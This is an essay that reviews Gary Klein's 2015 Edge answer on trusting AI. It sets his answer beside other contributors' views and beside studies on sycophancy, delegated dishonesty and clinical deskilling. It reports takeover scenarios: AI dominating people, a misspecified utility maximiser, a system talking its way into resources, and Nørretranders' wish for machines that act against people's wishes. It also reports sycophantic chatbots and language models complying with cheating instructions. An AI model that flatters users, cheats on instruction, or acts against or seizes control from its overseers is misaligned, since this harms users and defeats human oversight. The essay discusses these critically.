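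The conclusion needs two more premises that Klein doesn't state. One is that somebody has to be in control, so the only choice is between untrustworthy people and trustworthy machines. The other is that a trustworthy partner would still be trustworthy once it had control. Neither is obvious. People have long dealt with untrustworthy rulers by dividing power among several of them, and we trust colleagues largely because they can't simply overrule everyone else.

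A benevolent AI could still dominate people, just as a well-meaning dog owner decides when the dog eats and where it goes. People in Klein's imagined future would be in roughly the dog's position, though he doesn't make that comparison himself. An AI with that much control would no longer be the collaborator he describes earlier, because there would be no give and take. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, but people under an AI's control would be vulnerable whether they were willing or not.

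Klein's own account of trust raises a further difficulty, because he says that people trust those who share their values. Humans who had stopped caring about trustworthiness would not share the values of a trustworthy AI and might not recognise it as trustworthy. An outside observer could still call the outcome good, but the people living under it would have little basis for agreeing.

Klein offers no evidence that phones or Twitter have these effects. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy are more relevant to his worry than anything in the essay, although they concern chatbots. People who had read a sycophantic response were 28 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict than those who had read a non-sycophantic one, and they considered themselves more in the right. After live conversations about real conflicts, the difference in willingness was 10 percent.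 Some of this difference may come from the non-sycophantic chatbot making people more willing to apologise, since the two groups were compared only with each other. The experiments also measured people's intentions right after a single conversation, whereas Klein describes a change of character over many years.

Delegating a task to a machine can affect honesty as well. In Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants rolled a die in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest. Other participants had a machine report for them:

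| How people instructed the machine | Share who asked for honest reports |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75 percent |
| Chose example data to train it on | About 50 percent |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15 percent |

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to tell the machine outright to lie. The last figure may exaggerate how many meant to cheat, since any setting short of full accuracy counted as a request for some cheating. Participants came from the same population but behaved very differently depending on the controls they were given, so the results don't show that machines made anyone a less honest person. A designer could probably prevent much of the dishonesty by making people spell out what they want.

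When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people. About half of the human agents told to cheat fully refused, even though they stood to earn more by obeying, while GPT-4 and the other models in the study, which are now old, overwhelmingly complied. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A machine as obedient as a faithful dog may suit the person giving the orders, but other people have little reason to trust it.

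## Other answers to the same question, and who has cited Klein's

Klein's fellow contributors to Edge disagreed about how obedient a thinking machine should be and whether people would ever have to fight one for control.

### Whether to expect a struggle

The psychologist Robert Provine (2015), in *Irrational Machines and Humans*, saw no sign that people would have trouble keeping their machines "on a leash." He thought humans would win any contest, partly through cunning, deception, suspicion and unpredictability, which confuse less flexible opponents. Klein ends his essay worrying that humans may become untrustworthy, while Provine counts traits such as deception as an advantage. Provine assumes that machines will stay less flexible and imaginative than people, which was a safer assumption in 2015 than it is now.

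The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, compares the idea of an AI takeover to an urban legend that is just plausible enough to repeat and has a thrilling punch line. The technology writer Nicholas Carr, who posted his answer on his blog, Rough Type (2015), expects machines to keep doing what their programmers want and doesn't think they will turn people into "servants or pets."

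Both men still think machines' mindlessness makes them dangerous. Carr's example is Knight Capital, a Wall Street firm that switched on a new trading program in August 2012. The firm's programmers needed 45 minutes to find and fix a bug in it, and by then the program had made more than four million deals, run up $7 billion in mistaken trades and nearly bankrupted the firm. Carr complains that such software can't question its own actions, which is close to Klein's complaint about the GPS.

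The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes the danger to humanity more seriously. His answer on Edge also explains how it might arise, which Klein's essay does not. AI researchers mostly try to build machines that maximise expected utility. A person gives the machine a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how desirable it is. For each action it could take, the machine estimates the probability of each outcome, multiplies it by that outcome's number and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total.

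A machine can do all this very well and still make terrible decisions if the numbers don't match what people care about. If its only goal were to make paper clips, it might turn everything within reach into paper clips. Russell thinks such a mismatch could even end the human species if the machines were more capable than people. To those who think the risk is centuries away, he points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

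Provine is reassured because nobody is close to building swaggering robots with an "urge to reproduce." This doesn't answer Russell, whose machine has no wish to dominate anyone and does damage only because it pursues the wrong goal well. Keeping machines on a leash is a better reply. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich makes a version of it in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), a selection of excerpts published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk. Dietterich worries most about automated systems that design new machines and give them resources and autonomy. He thinks engineers can, in practice, easily limit the resources, as they already do when they test new devices. He considers it science fiction that a devious system could talk its way into getting more, as some people argue.

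### What kind of machine to build

John Markoff, then a reporter at *The New York Times*, gives the answer closest to Klein's. In *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners?* (2015), he argues that designers should aim for "colleagues rather than servants." He begins with the philosopher Hegel's idea that slavery dehumanises the master as well as the slave. Klein wants machines to be colleagues so that they and people won't fight, whereas Markoff is more concerned about what having servants does to people.

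Markoff compares the machine he wants to a musical accompanist. I think this is a better model than Klein's friend with the map, because a singer with an accompanist still has to sing. Klein's friend does the navigating, and a driver with a very good navigator could forget the way as easily as one with a GPS.

Russell is more specific than Klein about how a machine could come to share human values. He suggests inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what someone does and works out which goals would explain it. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that the owner values coffee, without wanting any itself. Russell expects this to be hard in practice, because people are inconsistent and weak-willed and their values differ from place to place. No one knows how much more harm a small error in values might do as machines become more capable.

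Russell would make the machine unsure about human values and averse to risk, so that it talks to people at length before it does anything serious. In Klein's example, the driver asks the machine whether it is sure, whereas Russell would have the machine check with the driver first.

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom MIRI also excerpts, suggest that people may never follow what such systems do step by step. They say it may be enough to learn from experience when to trust a system's recommendations and where it works best. Klein asks for more, since he thinks trust depends partly on understanding how a partner thinks. But people often rely on a colleague's judgment because it has been good before, even when they can't say how the colleague reaches it.

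In *Love*, the Danish writer Tor Nørretranders (2015) wants something close to the opposite of a domesticated machine. He observes that the most powerful natural information processors, such as whales, elephants and humans, are mammals that learn by trial and error over a long childhood. They can safely make mistakes because older animals look after them, and this love gives them the confidence to explore. He argues that thinking machines will need the same treatment, in a place more like a kindergarten than a laboratory, and that they will have to be "not tame, but wild," and sometimes act against people's wishes.

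Klein asks how a person could trust a machine, while Nørretranders wants the machine to trust people. He expects such a machine to be benevolent, because he thinks unselfishness benefits the unselfish in the long run. That may be true among humans, who need one another, but a machine that doesn't need people might have much less reason to be kind to them. Hand-reared wolves aren't an encouraging precedent either, since by one account of the dog's origins, most of them returned to the wild as adults.

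### Losing the ability to do without machines

Markoff and Dennett also discuss the danger of machines domesticating people, though neither uses that word. Klein's title may suggest this danger, but his essay leaves it out.

Markoff claims that the Romans let their Greek slaves do their thinking for them until those in power could no longer think independently. He offers no evidence for this. His point about GPS is better supported, since he mentions research suggesting that people who rely on it get worse at remembering and reasoning about space. He also worries that young people let algorithms choose for them, from a restaurant to a marriage partner.

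Dennett's argument is more careful. He thinks people are about to hand control of their civilisation to machines that can't think, and will hardly notice because every step is sensible. There is no reason to do long sums on paper when a calculator is faster, or to memorise train timetables that are on your phone. If a machine diagnoses illness better than any doctor, patients won't want the doctor to overrule it, and a doctor who does will risk a malpractice suit.

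Dennett sees nothing wrong with this as long as people don't overestimate what the machines understand and don't let their own skills decline. Keeping those skills may be hard, because a doctor who always follows the machine gets little practice at working without it. Dennett would probably also distrust Klein's AI collaborator, because he thinks people already credit machines with too much understanding, and a machine that talked like a favourite colleague would make that mistake easier.

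In his answer, Carr worries about software that replaces people instead of helping them, and about hidden code that lets its owners watch and manipulate everyone else. He doesn't discuss skill loss. The loss of autonomy that worries him comes from the power of the people who control the software, and users could suffer it without losing any ability.

### Finding polyps without the AI

Colonoscopy is a good test of Dennett's worry about doctors, because they can do it with or without AI and their performance has an accepted measure, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The system marked possible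 polyps on the doctor's screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience. Before the introduction, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

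Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI help become less focused and motivated without it, but they didn't measure this. Doctors with 28 years of practice are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma, so if the AI did cause the drop, a lapse in attention seems more likely than a loss of knowledge.

Something else may have caused the drop in detection, because the researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than before they had it. Either the AI failed to make up for a decline in the doctors'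 skill, or another factor, such as the workload or the mix of patients, lowered detection both with and without AI. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, hardly changed.

In a letter of the same title to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when a machine reliably detects polyps. They think this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the machine is unavailable or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses, and that better trials were needed to tell whether the effect was real.

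The main follow-up so far found no lasting loss. For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more:

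| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 1,000 colonoscopies or fewer | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after having AI than before. But the trial could have missed a modest loss. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14, and nearly two years of extra practice may have hidden a decline. The measure also excludes the smallest polyps.

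Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. He and his Norwegian co-authors propose that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. If so, the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) counts against this explanation. It followed a single centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years. Pedersen and colleagues object that this result is also hard to interpret, because doctors may improve naturally over such a long period.

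The doctors may also have relied on the AI to different degrees. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used such systems. Early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert, while most late-career ones stopped using the AI because they found its false alarms distracting and thought it rarely showed them anything important. The experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may not have come to depend on it much. Dennett expected machines to be so much better than doctors that ignoring them would be indefensible, but this hasn't happened yet for experienced endoscopists.

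People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a June 2026 article in Scientific American, describes a randomised trial in which researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. Those prompted to use the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others, and did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code. The trial measured what people had just learned, so it doesn't show that experienced engineers lose what they already know.

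The same article describes a study of accountants that comes closer to showing such a loss. The accountants had used an automated system that didn't involve AI for more than a decade, and when it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

It isn't clear that turning AI into a collaborator would prevent any of this. Budzyń and colleagues name explainable AI as a possible remedy, since a doctor who sees the reasons for an alert might keep exercising judgment. But coding assistants can already explain their work when asked, and the engineers who used one still learned less. To keep its partner skilled, an AI collaborator might sometimes have to withhold help, as a good teacher does.

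### Citations and reviews

Almost no one seems to have written about Klein's essay. A search for its title turns up a machine-written summary, but no scholarly article or book review that names it. Ben Shneiderman's 2020 paper on human-centered AI, where one might expect to find the essay mentioned, cites Klein's 2004 "team player" paper instead.

The 2015 question got plenty of attention. Edge has a page of reprinted press coverage in which newspapers chose their favourite answers. *El Mundo* in Spain picked Dennett, Nick Bostrom, Steven Pinker and the physicist Frank Wilczek, and *La Nación* in Argentina picked six, including Carr and Pinker. Klein appears on that page only in the list of contributors. MIRI selected 32 answers, all by computer scientists and software engineers, which left out psychologists like Klein.

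Barkun and colleagues recommend treating polyp-detecting AI as a "partner rather than a passive tool," which is almost exactly the change Klein hoped for. They don't cite him, though, and the similarity alone isn't evidence that they read his essay. They draw on research about delegating tasks to machines and on studies of trust in automation, a field Klein considered too narrow.
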